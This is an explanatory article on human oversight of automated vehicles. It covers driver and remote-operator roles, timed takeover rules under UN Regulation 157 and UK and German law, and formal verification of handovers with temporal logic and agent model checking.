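# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles: when a person should intervene, and how formal models represent it

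## The people who supervise automated vehicles, and what a formal model of them is

Human oversight of automated vehicles covers every arrangement in which a person can take over from the driving software, override it or advise it. The people who do this include motorists behind the wheel of cars that steer themselves on the motorway, employees who sit in prototypes during road tests, control-room staff who help driverless taxis past obstacles, and pilots of drones that fly their own routes. Each of them supervises a vehicle agent, the software that decides what the vehicle does next, and needs to know when to step in.

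Engineers who want evidence that such an arrangement is safe can test it on the road, simulate it, or build a formal model of it. A formal model is a mathematical description of the vehicle and the person, exact enough for a computer to prove things about every behaviour the description allows. Proof appeals to engineers partly because road testing is slow. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite an estimate that an automated car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could trust its safety statistics. A complete model has to describe the machine, its surroundings and the person. Wang and Pinto, who write about aviation, consider the person the hardest to model because engineers design the machine and know its surroundings but have no comparable knowledge of the person.

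### Who drives, who watches and who is the fallback

Descriptions of the human roles usually start with SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). For the person, the levels differ in who performs the driving task (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it) and who must act as the fallback when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

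Up to Level 2, the person is a supervising driver. The car may hold its lane and its distance from the car ahead, but the person is still driving, watches the road throughout, and is the fallback. A plain-language SAE chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) says these drivers are driving even with their feet off the pedals and "must constantly supervise".

At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and conditions it was designed for). The person in the driving seat may look away but remains the fallback. The system can issue a transition demand, which is a request that the person resume driving. According to ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the demand.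 The time budget is the time between the demand and the moment by which the person must be in control. Takeover time, which experimenters have measured many times, is the time between the demand and the person's first deliberate control input.

FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, follows J3016 in requiring the Level 3 user to be receptive to evident failures of the vehicle as well as to the system's requests. After a tyre bursts, for example, the user has to act even if no request arrives.

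At Levels 4 and 5, the vehicle is its own fallback, so it must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Its designers may lock the occupants out of the controls if they think that is safer. Many Level 3 cars can also stop themselves, but ISO/SAE do not treat this ability as guaranteed at that level, since a car may manage it where there is an empty hard shoulder but not where there is none. They call the stop that follows a Level 3 driver's prolonged failure to respond a "failure mitigation strategy", and class it as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving system. The broader term "minimal risk manoeuvre" covers anything the vehicle does by itself to reach a safe state when nobody takes over, such as a controlled stop.

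The levels describe design intentions. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, object that the scale combines two separate matters in one number, what the system can do and what the person must do, and that people read the numbers as a ladder of progress although the standard treats them only as categories. Their own evidence is thin, consisting of a three-hour workshop with seven experts and some desk research, but anyone can check the complaint about the single number against the definitions. They also cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

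A vehicle's automation level does not by itself determine whether someone supervises it. A company developing a Level 4 car, which by design needs nobody in the driving seat, may still put a safety driver there to watch the road and intervene because it does not yet trust the design. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver"; the industry consortium AVSC (2019) treats "safety operator" as a synonym. The 2020 guidance excluded test drivers who do the same job remotely, on the ground that too little was known about such testing. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) later set out an endorsement for this work, earned by examination.

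Drone rules have no such levels and start by defining a person's role. Under the eCFR's *Remote pilot in command*, the US regulation for small drones, one designated pilot is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. A neighbouring section lets an uncertified person work the controls only under a pilot who can take direct control. That pilot supervises the novice as a safety driver supervises a prototype's software.

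### Help from a distance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives advice or permission while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates directly. It is less clear whether an operator who clicks a row of waypoints on a screen for the car to follow is assisting or driving.

In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) classify such cases by where the human input enters the driving software. The software first senses (detects objects and predicts their movement), then plans (picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed) and then acts (turns the plan into steering and braking). The person is assisting if the vehicle processes their input at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. An operator who clicks waypoints is therefore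 assisting, because the waypoints go to the planner.

The operator's equipment therefore doesn't show whether the operator is driving the vehicle or assisting it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped before a dark patch it cannot identify, perhaps only a shadow. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals "drives" straight on, but the vehicle treats this only as advice that the patch is safe to drive over. Germany's "technical supervisor" for Level 4 vehicles is also an assistant by this test, because the vehicle has to check every manoeuvre the supervisor proposes and may refuse it.

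The criterion is simple and suits block diagrams, but it is less suited to deciding who is responsible. When an assistant tells the car that the patch ahead is clear, the car may ignore an object it had correctly detected, and outside its operational design domain it can no longer be relied on to avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues therefore make continuous monitoring mandatory in that situation. The software still steers, but for those few metres safety depends on the assistant's judgement. A model in which assistants cannot cause a crash would leave out this dependence.

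### Who may, who must, and who decides

Arguments about oversight often treat three questions as one: who may intervene, who must intervene, and who decides when to intervene. Looking at each role separately shows that these questions have different answers.

| Role | May step in | Must step in | Who judges that the moment has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Levels 1 and 2) | At any time | Whenever safety requires it, with or without a warning | The driver |
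| Level 3 driver | Normally at any time | After a transition demand or an evident vehicle failure | The vehicle agent, or the driver when a failure is evident |
| Occupant at Levels 4 and 5 | Only if the design permits | Never | The vehicle agent |
| Safety driver | At any time | Whenever the prototype errs dangerously | The safety driver |
| Remote assistant | On request, or on noticing a need | When the vehicle asks for help | Vehicle agent or assistant |
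| Remote driver | On request, or on noticing a need | Throughout the stretch they drive | Vehicle agent or remote driver |
| Pilot of a small US drone | At any time | When the flight would put others at undue risk | The pilot |

A takeover is any transfer of driving from the vehicle agent to a person, started by either one. An override is a takeover that the person starts without being asked. In the Level 3 row, the driver has the duty to take over, but the software mostly determines when that is necessary. If the software fails to detect a situation it can't handle, it doesn't ask the driver to take over, and a driver who is reading a book has broken no rule. At Level 2, the driver would be at fault for not catching the same failure.

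The judge can also be a third component, separate from both the person and the vehicle agent. Shi and colleagues mention a controller in a remotely driven vehicle that blocks steering commands likely to end in a collision, and so determines from moment to moment whether the person's intervention takes effect.

Two common phrases sort these arrangements more coarsely. A human is "in the loop" if the system needs their input or takeover to work correctly, and "on the loop" if the system acts alone while they watch and may override it. One way to tell the two apart is to consider what would happen without the person. A Level 2 car soon fails without its driver, so the driver is in the loop. A Level 3 driver is free to look away but is still in the loop, because the design relies on the driver to respond to a takeover request. A pilot watching a drone fly a route it can complete alone is on the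 loop. A robotaxi's remote assistant is somewhere between the two, since the car can stop safely without help but may be unable to finish the trip.

Neither phrase indicates how good the oversight is. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, which compares American policy on weapons and on cars, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote a US delegation on an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes a weapon system recommends. That operator is fully in the loop but exercises hardly any judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, a person's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, the trust one can place in the machine's performance.

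### A handover in four states

In a small example model, a clock ticks once a second, and at each tick the car is in exactly one of four conditions, called states: automated driving (A), request pending (R), human driving (H) or minimal risk manoeuvre (M). A transition is a permitted step from one tick to the next, including a step that leaves the car in the same state.

| State now | Possible states at the next tick |
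|---|---|
| A, automated driving | A, R (transition demand) or H (override) |
| R, request pending | R, H (the driver takes over) or M (the vehicle gives up waiting) |
| H, human driving | H or A (the driver switches the automation on) |
| M, minimal risk manoeuvre | M or H (the driver takes over) |

A behaviour of the model is any endless sequence that obeys the table, such as A, A, R, R, H, H and then H for ever. A property is a statement that each behaviour either satisfies or violates. Temporal logic is a notation for writing such statements unambiguously, and three of its operators are used most often. $\mathbf{X}\,p$ ("next") means that $p$ holds at the following tick. $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") means that $p$ holds now or at some later tick. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always") means that $p$ holds now and at every later tick. A model satisfies a property only if all its behaviours satisfy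 it.

One thing a driver would want is that the car never silently withdraws a request and carries on by itself, since someone halfway to the wheel would then not know who was driving. In temporal logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(R \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg A)$$

The model satisfies the property that whenever a request is pending, the next state is not automated driving. This is because the table's row for R leads only to R, H or M, and every step of a behaviour must be in the table.

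Another reasonable wish is that every request come to some end, either with the driver in control or with the car bringing itself to safety:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(R \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,(H \lor M))$$

This property fails because the table allows the behaviour A, R, R, R and so on forever, in which the car's request continues and the driver never answers. Adding the time budget to the model fixes this. Ten copies of R, counting down from ten to one, replace the single R, and the last copy leads only to H or M. Every request then ends within ten ticks, so the property holds.

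Model checking automates what the last two paragraphs did by hand. A program explores every state the model can reach and looks for a violation of the stated property. For a property like the first, a violation is a single forbidden step, and for one like the second, it is a loop that the system can repeat forever without reaching its goal. When the program finds a violation, it prints the behaviour that caused it, called a counterexample, which is often more useful to the designer than a bare pass. Model checking becomes harder as the number of states grows. Adding twenty speed bands, three lanes and a ten-step countdown would multiply the four states to as many as 2,400, and a realistic traffic scene has far more.

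Wang and Pinto contrast this with simulation, which tests chosen scenarios and can always miss one. A proof covers everything in the model but nothing the modeller left out. State H, for instance, records that the person has control, but not whether the person knows it. Pilots have long suffered from mode confusion, a mismatch between what an operator believes the machine is doing and what it is really doing. One cause that Wang and Pinto list is a mode change that the operator never explicitly commanded. In the toy model, a knee against the steering wheel could trigger the step from A to H. To catch that, the modeller can add a second copy of the four states for what the driver believes, which gives sixteen combinations. The combination to rule out is the car being in H while the driver believes it is in A, because then nobody is driving.

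In synthesis, the engineer specifies a property and marks which transitions the vehicle controls and which the person controls. An algorithm then constructs a controller that meets the property, if one exists. For the goal "reach H or M", the algorithm works backwards from those two states. Success is guaranteed from R because the vehicle can always choose to begin the manoeuvre. If the goal is H alone, no controller can guarantee success from R, because only the driver can take the step from R to H and may never do so.

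Synthesis also guarantees only the properties exactly as they are written. A controller that starts the manoeuvre one tick after every request satisfies the second property. So does one that never issues a request, because a statement about what follows a request is trivially true when there are none. Engineers have to rule out such controllers with further properties, for example that the car always issues a request before it leaves its operational design domain and always gives the driver a minimum time to answer.

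The models so far describe what can happen but not how likely it is. A Markov decision process adds probabilities. It has states, actions available in each state, and known probabilities for what follows each action. In R, the vehicle agent might choose between "wait" and "stop now". Waiting leads to H with probability 0.3 and back to R with probability 0.7, while stopping always leads to M. Given a penalty for each outcome, a solver can find the rule for choosing actions that has the lowest expected penalty, or the rule most likely to satisfy a property. "Markov" means that the probabilities for each action depend only on the present state. Unless the modeller adds states to distinguish them, a driver in the model who has ignored nine seconds of warnings is therefore as likely to react in the next second as one who has just heard the first warning.

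### What stands for the person

The operator model is the part of a formal model that represents the human. Most disagreements between published results on handovers come from differences in this part. One can see the effect by keeping the car and its ten-second countdown fixed and checking, for each operator model, whether a handover request always leads to human driving before the countdown ends.

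The simplest model treats the person as an unrestricted input, so at any time step the driver may do anything the controls allow, or nothing. Any guarantee that depends on the driver acting then fails, because the model allows a driver who never moves. Modellers like this choice because it assumes nothing about people, so whatever they prove also holds for drunk, sleeping and malicious drivers. Wang and Pinto found it in much of the formal work on mode confusion in cockpits, where the pilot appears only as a stream of inputs to the machine. The drawback is that many useful designs fail the check because of behaviour no real driver would show, such as grabbing and releasing the wheel every second for an hour.

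At the other extreme, a model can fix the delay, so that the driver always takes over exactly $d$ seconds after a transition demand. The property holds if $d$ is at most ten and fails otherwise, so the choice of $d$ matters a great deal. If $d$ is the average takeover time, a budget slightly longer than average passes the check, although almost half of all drivers would be late if takeover times were spread evenly around the average. Using the slowest time ever measured is safer, but the next driver may be slower still.

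A probability distribution preserves the spread in response times. With the odds given above, a 0.3 chance of takeover in each second, the chance that the driver takes over within ten seconds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. The engineer then checks whether this probability is high enough, rather than whether the property is true or false. Doubling the countdown to twenty seconds raises the figure to 99.9%. But if one driver in ten is asleep and will not respond at all, while the other nine behave as before, the chance within ten seconds falls to about 87%, and no countdown can raise it above 90%. Both models could have come from the same handful of quick responses in a laboratory. They differ largely in whether a driver who fails to respond in one second is more likely to fail in the next, which averages do not show.

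Wang and Pinto also describe richer operator models. Task models break an activity into small actions and let the modeller insert errors, such as a skipped step. Cognitive models are instead meant to derive errors from how attention and memory work, but they are larger and harder to check. Few of the formal models in their survey could handle probabilities.

The remaining option is to model the person as a player in a game, who chooses moves in response to the vehicle's. In the most pessimistic version, the driver is an opponent who tries to defeat the property. This is the synthesis problem again, because the vehicle must win against every possible driver, which it cannot do when the human is driving. A more realistic version gives the driver goals. A Level 3 driver who is halfway through a message wants to finish it but also wants to avoid being stopped on a motorway. Such a driver may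 learn that the first warning is harmless and respond only to the last one. If the designers then make the warnings start earlier, the driver can wait longer, which a model with fixed probabilities would not predict. The modeller has to specify what drivers want and how far ahead they think, and a controller that is optimal under one set of assumptions may do badly under another.

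## What the law says about when a human must step in

The law specifies some of the details needed to model a handover, such as how long a car must wait for its driver to take over before it stops. Vehicle-approval rules set out what a car must be able to do before manufacturers may sell it, while traffic law governs how people behave inside it. A handover depends on both, and different legislators usually write them. An engineer can read either kind of law as a specification by asking what triggers the intervention, who has to act, how long that person has, and what the vehicle does if nobody acts.

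### Lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most exact rules on when a human must step in. It covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. It first capped speed at 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

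| Event | When the car must issue a transition demand |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough that the car could still stop by itself before reaching it |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | On detecting it |
| Failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detecting it |
| Driver leaves the seat for more than a second, or unbuckles | When it happens |
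| Driver shows too few signs of being available | After at most 15 seconds of warnings |
| Driver presses a pedal or sets the indicator, beyond an accidental touch | When it happens |

Once the demand begins, the car keeps driving. It may slow down but should not stop unless the situation requires it, and built-in screens stop showing films or games. Within four seconds the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand began. It may begin the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of braking. During the manoeuvre, the car aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and comes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

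Once a demand has begun, it can end only with the system switched off or the manoeuvre under way. The car may not withdraw the demand and carry on, which is the same rule as $\mathbf{G}\,(R \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg A)$ in the four-state model.

The regulation also covers drivers who might not hear a transition demand. A driver counts as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have each confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must warn the driver at once, and if the driver has not responded after 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver faints and the car takes the full time allowed at each step, at least 55 seconds pass between the driver's last confirmed sign of availability and the start of the minimal risk manoeuvre. The software is meant to drive safely throughout, so the wait is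 dangerous only if the software also requires the driver to intervene.

The regulation's detailed clauses limit how drivers can override the system, although its introduction describes this as possible at any time. Steering has to exceed a threshold of force and duration, and the system switches off only if the driver is holding the wheel, which should prevent most accidental takeovers, such as from a knee bumping the wheel. Braking without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a transition demand, but leaves the system on. The car may also weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

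### Assisted driving and the next UN regulation

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 features, which it calls driver control assistance systems. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the driver always remains responsible for control, so there is no handover to be timed. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds, and eventually stop if the warnings fail. The driver must act when a dangerous situation arises on the road, so a model that contains only the software's signals cannot represent the driver's duty.

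A third UN regulation will cover automated driving systems in general, on any kind of road. Many news reports said it was adopted in a vote in Geneva on 24 June 2026, but it was still a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 treaty object within six months. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, in The Korea Herald, gives the number of parties as 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That looks unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. A UN official told the article's reporters to expect entry into force in January 2027.

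The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 treaty. They voted for an identical text under a 1998 agreement, which gives each country more discretion. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and may give notice that it cannot.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security vendor's summary, describes two classes of feature in the new rules, those that need a "fallback user" to resume driving on request and those that don't. For features that need a fallback user, the system must check that the user is ready before it hands over, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user doesn't respond. A drafting amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the readiness check includes where the user is looking.

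The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. In session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the new rules depend more on audits of the manufacturer, monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer would then have more room to argue for its own time budget, and might use a formal model to do so. An inspector would have fewer numbers to check the argument against.

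### What the person in the driving seat owes

Regulation 157 binds manufacturers and leaves the driver's conduct to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered that conduct since 2017. Drivers using a highly automated system may turn away from the traffic but must stay receptive enough (*wahrnehmungsbereit*) to take over without undue delay. They must do so when the system prompts them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds for either case.

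The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the waiting driver their own legal status, the user-in-charge. The Act defines this as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, "but is not controlling it", while an authorised feature drives (quoted in the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). Under section 7, *Transition demands* (2024), a transition demand requires this person to take control by the end of a stated period, which starts when the demand is made. Ministers must set requirements to ensure that the period is long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and that the vehicle deals safely with someone who doesn't.

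"Transition demand" therefore has different meanings in the two texts. In Regulation 157, it is a procedure that continues until the driver takes over or the car starts to stop itself. In the UK Act, it has a deadline, after which the person's legal position changes. A model built for one will not automatically fit the other, because only the UK Act requires a state for "deadline passed".

The UK deadline is not yet in force. The official text marks section 7 "prospective", and the government has planned to bring the whole scheme into operation in the second half of 2027. Until then, Britain relies on an older statute under which ministers list the vehicles they consider able to drive themselves. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* covers that list.

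### Vehicles with nobody in the driving seat

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in approved areas, provided that a human technical supervisor is available. The vehicle usually prompts the supervisor to step in. If it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it puts itself into a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data suffice and nobody would be endangered. When the vehicle signals that its driving function needs switching off, the supervisor must switch it off without delay. The Act sets no deadline in seconds. A slow answer to a proposal mostly just prolongs the wait, since the vehicle is already in a safe state, but a wrong answer could endanger people. Remote driving falls under a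 separate German ordinance, in force since December 2025.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, makes a similar distinction. Under its original text, a "remote intervention operator" may help the vehicle from outside but may not drive it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by a list of older laws from most of the Act, including Article 14, and the vehicle-approval regulation is on that list. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for AI safety components under vehicle law. The list also includes aviation law, as far as it concerns the design and sale of drones.

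In the UK, a vehicle with no user-in-charge will need a licensed operator, normally a company, that detects and responds to problems during the journey. The Act limits how far the operator can rely on its staff, because a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A vehicle can meet this definition if an assistant answers its occasional requests, but may not if the assistant watches a live feed, ready to stop it. Shi and colleagues advise that assistants monitor continuously whenever their input takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain. On a literal reading of the Act, following this advice could mean that the vehicle is not travelling autonomously while it is being monitored.

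California rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The new rules separate remote drivers from remote assistants, whereas the earlier ones had a single category of "remote operator", who might or might not be able to drive the vehicle. Under a January draft from the California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, putting an employee in the car to monitor it does not change whether the car counts as an autonomous test vehicle, so a company cannot avoid the rules by presenting a supervised Level 4 prototype as driver assistance.

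In California, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. Used Car News says the cars must then leave immediately, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the duty on the manufacturer, which must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A model should represent the manufacturer's instruction and the car's response as separate events, because a car stuck behind a fire engine may receive the instruction in time and still be unable to obey it.

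The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving or for the people who assist it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (July 2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements in March. Its list of current projects includes crash reporting and standards for cars without manual controls, but nothing on remote operation. Companies need an exemption to sell vehicles that do not meet existing standards, and NHTSA can attach any conditions it considers appropriate and revise them as the technology changes. The agency could use these conditions to impose remote oversight duties on individual companies.

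### Turning a clause into a timed property

Regulation 157's rule for an unresponsive driver translates into temporal logic fairly well, but it takes two properties. Let $s$ hold at the instant a transition demand starts, $M$ while the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, $H$ while the driver has control, and $S$ while a severe failure is present. A subscript on an operator limits it to that many seconds. The ten-second rule becomes:

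$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(s \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{<10}\,(M \rightarrow S)\big)$$

For ten seconds after any demand starts, in other words, the car performs the manoeuvre only if something has failed severely. This protects the driver's time to respond. It does nothing to make the car stop eventually, and a car that waited an hour would satisfy it. For that one needs a latest time, $b$:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(s \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\leq b}\,(H \lor M)\big)$$

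The regulation gives no value for $b$. For planned events, though, it can be calculated, because the car has to be able to stop before it reaches the event. Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$, the event is a distance $x$ ahead, and the car will brake at $a$. It covers $vb$ before braking and $v^2/2a$ while braking, and the two together must not exceed $x$. Hence

$$b = \frac{x}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

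At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), with braking at 4 m/s² and the exit 1 km away, $b$ is about 23 seconds. It falls to 10 seconds when the exit is 524 m away, so a car that holds its speed has to issue the demand at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h, it can issue the demand about 200 m before the exit.

If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane only 300 m ahead, the formula gives less than four seconds, but the first property forbids a minimal risk manoeuvre for ten. If the driver does nothing, no controller can satisfy both, and a synthesis tool would report that the specification cannot be met. The regulation avoids this contradiction because it requires the system to keep driving during the demand, which includes stopping behind an obstacle. Such a stop counts as ordinary driving or emergency braking, not as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Using $M$ for every automatic stop would therefore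 give the model a conflict that is not in the law.

ISO 26262, the standard carmakers use to manage electrical and electronic faults, rates hazards partly by how likely a driver is to keep control. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a different measure for vehicles whose fallback is another system: the probability that the vehicle completes its own fallback within a fixed time and without creating new hazards. The developer would record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe state, and would state the conditions under which the success rate holds.

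The human half contains words with no such measurements behind them. Regulation 157 requires the demand to come early enough to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. This is a separate clause from the ten-second rule, so a car that always waits ten seconds has not thereby satisfied it. (The 2013 US policy statement behind the first synthesis method was no more exact, with its "sufficiently comfortable transition time".) If $T$ is the time a driver needs, the natural translation is

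$$\Pr(T \leq b) \geq p,$$

but someone has to choose $p$ and decide which drivers to count. Requiring 99% of alert drivers to succeed is a different law from requiring 99% of everyone with a licence. It also matters whether $T$ ends when the driver touches the wheel or when the driver has understood the traffic.

"Receptive" is harder still, because it describes a state of mind. Regulation 157 replaces it with signs a camera can detect, which makes the property checkable but changes its meaning. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so they would pass this check. Experiments would be needed to show whether that driver would react to a warning. The German duty to notice "obvious circumstances" is similarly hard to model, because the model would need to represent what is obvious to a person who is allowed to look away.

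The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade association, told NHTSA that there is currently no objective way to quantify the new UN text's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". That is true of driving as a whole, but regulators can set numbers for specific situations, as Regulation 157 does for cut-ins. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision exceeds $v_{\text{rel}}/12 + 0.35$ seconds, where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. This applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The Alliance wants more scenario-based metrics of this kind, but regulators would need a great many to replace the general phrase.

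### Blame for the last few seconds

Traffic law has traditionally held the driver responsible for how a car moves. That fits badly when the same law has let the driver look away until seconds before a crash. The manufacturer decides when the car demands that the driver take over and how long the driver has to respond, and the driver must make sense of the traffic in that time. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human can be blamed despite having little control over an automated system. If drivers take the blame, manufacturers have less reason to give them more time, but a driver who can never be punished has less reason to put down the phone.

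Once the relevant part of the UK Act is in force, prosecutors will not be able to charge a user-in-charge over the way the vehicle drives itself, but this immunity lapses if the person has not taken over by the end of the transition period. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in general, that the immunity had not lapsed. If they rely on an exception that preserves the immunity, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exception does not apply.

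A driver will rarely be able to prove such things from memory. Most of the evidence will come from the vehicle, and Regulation 157 requires a working data recorder before the system can switch on, so that investigators can reconstruct who was driving. But the accused driver then depends on records from equipment the manufacturer designed, even though the manufacturer might be blamed instead.

The deadline also creates an incentive to wait. A user-in-charge is by definition someone who is not controlling the vehicle, so a person who takes the wheel after three seconds appears to lose that status from then on, while one who waits keeps it until the period ends. A court would judge the early responder against what a competent and careful driver would have done in the circumstances, which weakens the incentive. Still, in a game model of the handover that included legal penalties, waiting might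 be the driver's best strategy, even though the safest moment to take over could be earlier.

Immunity from prosecution does not stop victims from being compensated. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, who may be the manufacturer. German law makes the vehicle's keeper liable for injuries regardless of fault, and also makes the driver liable unless they can show that they were not to blame.

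The argument for holding the company responsible is much stronger when no one is in the driving seat, since the company chose the software, the staffing and the route. California now lets police cite the company for a moving violation. Germany still places duties on the technical supervisor as an individual. The supervisor may have only a few camera images to judge a proposed manoeuvre from. The vehicle's keeper must buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

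## Model checking the vehicle agent and its handovers

The vehicle agent decides when to request a takeover, how long to wait for the driver and when to give up control. The agent's side of a handover is software, so a computer can check it exhaustively. Much of the research on such checks comes from Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues at the University of Liverpool, who write the agent in a programming language designed for them.

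### Beliefs, goals and plans

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) divides an autonomous system into a control system, which does continuous work such as holding a lane, and an agent, which makes discrete decisions such as whether to change lanes. The agent is a program that follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which beliefs, desires and intentions are all stored as data. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

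The programmer mainly writes plans. In Gwendolen, the Liverpool group's language, each plan has a trigger (a new belief or goal), a guard (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a body (the steps to carry out). The agent repeats a short cycle in which it turns sensor readings and messages into beliefs, picks an intention, finds the first plan that fits and carries out one step. It doesn't learn or invent plans, which would be a serious limitation in ordinary traffic but gives the model checker a fixed program to explore.

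The checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the program itself, whereas ordinary model checking explores a model of the program. Wherever a run could continue in several ways, for instance because a message may or may not arrive, AJPF tries each of them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same tools partly because the checking happens before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down.

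Properties checked with AJPF can refer to what the agent believes, wants, intends and does. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues used such properties to prove that when a simulated taxi cannot avoid a collision, its agent always picks the obstacle that would damage the vehicle least.

A conventional safety property says that nothing bad ever happens, or $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$. Dennis and colleagues check a different one, in which $B$ stands for "the agent believes that":

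$$\mathbf{G}\,B(\neg\text{bad})$$

In other words, the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They argue that a guarantee about the real world would rest on assumptions hidden so deep in a model that its users might never find them. A guarantee about decisions needs fewer assumptions. It also addresses whether the agent would decide as a human operator would with the same information, which they consider a central question.

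The drawback is that the agent's beliefs can be false. Suppose a vehicle agent may hand over control only when it believes the driver is ready. AJPF can prove that the agent never breaks this rule, but if the cabin camera classifies a daydreaming driver as ready, the car hands over to someone who isn't. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the agent asks the driver to take over and yields control as specified. Experiments are needed to test whether the camera classifies drivers correctly and whether drivers respond.

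### Joining and leaving a platoon

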